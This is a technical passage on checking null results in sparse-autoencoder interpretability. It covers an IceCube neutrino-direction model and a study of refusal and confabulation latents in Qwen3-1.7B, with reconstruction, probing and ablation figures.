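The neutrino study is a useful test of the procedure because its researchers checked the reconstruction before interpreting any null result. Their model estimates a neutrino's direction from flashes of light in IceCube, a detector buried in Antarctic ice. It summarises each event in an activation with 256 entries, which a small output network, the direction head, turns into a direction. The SAE has 1,024 latents, with an average of 16 active per event.

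The SAE explained 99.4% of the variance. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction moved the predicted direction by an average of 0.65°, while replacing it with the mean activation moved it by 56°. The researchers conclude that reconstruction error can't explain their later null results.

This holds for null results about the direction head, because the 0.65° measures the effect of the reconstruction error on that head. The figure is weaker evidence about other properties, because a property that the head does not use could lie entirely in the missing 0.6% of the variance without changing the direction.

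In one null result of this other kind, no single latent passed the study's tests for whether an event is long or compact. For four related properties, the table shows the share of variance that linear models predicted on held-out events, and the number of latents needed to reach 90% of the score from all latents.

| Property | Activation | All latents | Best single latent | Latents needed for 90% |
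|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 32 |
| Straightness | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 128 |
| Vertical extent | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 256 |
| Concentration of charge | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 256 |

For the first three properties, the latents together predict as well as the activation does, but the best single latent predicts much less well. This is consistent with the signal being spread across multiple latents. The numbers of latents required are upper limits, because the selection method doesn't try every combination.

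The concentration of charge fits a mixed diagnosis. The score falls from 0.60 on the activation to 0.51 on the latents, so the SAE probably lost some of this information despite its near-perfect reconstruction. The true loss in x̂ could be larger, because a model that uses all 1,024 latents is more flexible than one that uses the 256 entries of x̂. Probing ε would help show how much of the information it contains.

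The study's null result for detector depth had a different cause, which was that the search looked at the wrong layer. At the final layer, layer 8, the best latent had an AUROC of 0.598. An SAE trained on layer 2 had a latent with an AUROC of 0.986, which barely changed when the researchers compared events that were similar in other respects. The final activation may still contain the information. The researchers report that probes can recover depth from the trained model, and if that is true at layer 8, the signal there is spread out.

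The researchers also tested whether the direction head uses the latents they did find. Removing the latent for bright, clean events changed the angular error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for unrelated latents that were active about as often. Removing a family of 194 related latents changed it by −0.02°, so the effect is unlikely to have been spread over many latents. In one of the four SAEs, removing the family changed the output by about 10°, but that family included a latent that the whole reconstruction depended on.

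As a positive control, they trained a second output network to predict the size of the model's error. Removing the same bright-event latent raised this predicted error by about 36%, so the intervention could detect an effect where one existed. The direction head may still get information about brightness by another route. Removing a different latent, one whose average strength rises with brightness, increased the angular error by 15.0° on bright events.

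### A refusal latent but no confabulation latent

Kazei studied confabulation, in which a model confidently gives a wrong answer instead of answering "I don't know". Qwen3-1.7B answered 784 factual questions, and the same model, prompted as a judge, labelled 235 answers as correct, 402 as wrong and 147 as refusals. Kazei read the activations at the last token of the prompt and used an SAE from Qwen Scope with 32,768 latents, 50 of them active at a time.

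The search found a clear refusal latent, number 2191. It was active before every refusal and before 49% of wrong answers. Adding its direction to the activation changed the model's most likely first word to a refusal opener, usually "As", on all 30 wrong answers tested. About a third of those answers became refusals.

The same search found no comparable latent for wrong answers. The strongest candidates responded to topics or phrasing. One, which responded to award-related vocabulary, was active before 22% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones, because the model was bad at questions about film awards. Kazei suggests that nothing in the model marks a confabulation. On this account, the model attempts an answer by default and confabulates when the fact is missing.

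Too little data could explain a missed latent only if the latent is weak. With 402 wrong and 235 correct answers, a test corrected for multiple comparisons across 32,768 latents could detect a Cohen's d of about 0.46, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.63. This assumes the questions are independent, but Kazei's audit found 63 groups of near-duplicates among the questions about recent events. Quantisation is an unlikely cause, since the model ran in a 16-bit format.

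Poor coverage is a much more serious possibility. Qwen Scope trained this SAE on the base model, while Kazei studied the instruction-tuned one. On the questions that the model refused or got wrong, the SAE explained only 50% of the variance, and its reconstructions had a mean cosine of 0.72 with the activations, so Kazei limits the claim to this SAE and this layer. The change of model may not be the main reason for the poor fit, because Galichin and colleagues found that SAEs for Qwen models lost little when moved from base to chat versions. Another possible reason is that the last token of a chat prompt is unlike most of the text in the SAE's training data.

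An earlier check had found a higher explained variance, 82%, but it used activations from a layer the SAE wasn't trained on. An SAE can therefore get a good reconstruction score even when the activations come from the wrong layer.

The refusal latent is a natural positive control, since the same search found it with the same SAE. But refusal is an easy case, because nearly all of the refusals began with the same phrase and a probe separated them from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.944. Finding such a strong signal doesn't show that the search could have found a weak one. Injecting a control at several strengths would test that.

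The raw activations partly support the explanation that there is little to find. The correctness probe beat the question-only classifier by only 4.3 percentage points in repeated balanced samples (range 1.7 to 7.5), and the margin was consistent with zero when Kazei compared only questions of similar difficulty. The corresponding margin for Llama 3.2 3B on another set of questions was 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B, so the null result can't be generalized to language models as a whole.

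It is also unclear whether the layer and token were the right ones to examine. The correctness probe did best at layer 18, while the SAE reads the output of the last of the model's 28 layers. Kazei also cites Orgad and colleagues, who found that information about truthfulness is concentrated at the tokens of the answer, which the model hasn't yet produced at the last token of the prompt. Comparing how well probes on x, x̂ and ε separate correct from wrong answers, at layer 18 and at the answer tokens, would show whether the SAE missed a signal or there was none in the activations.
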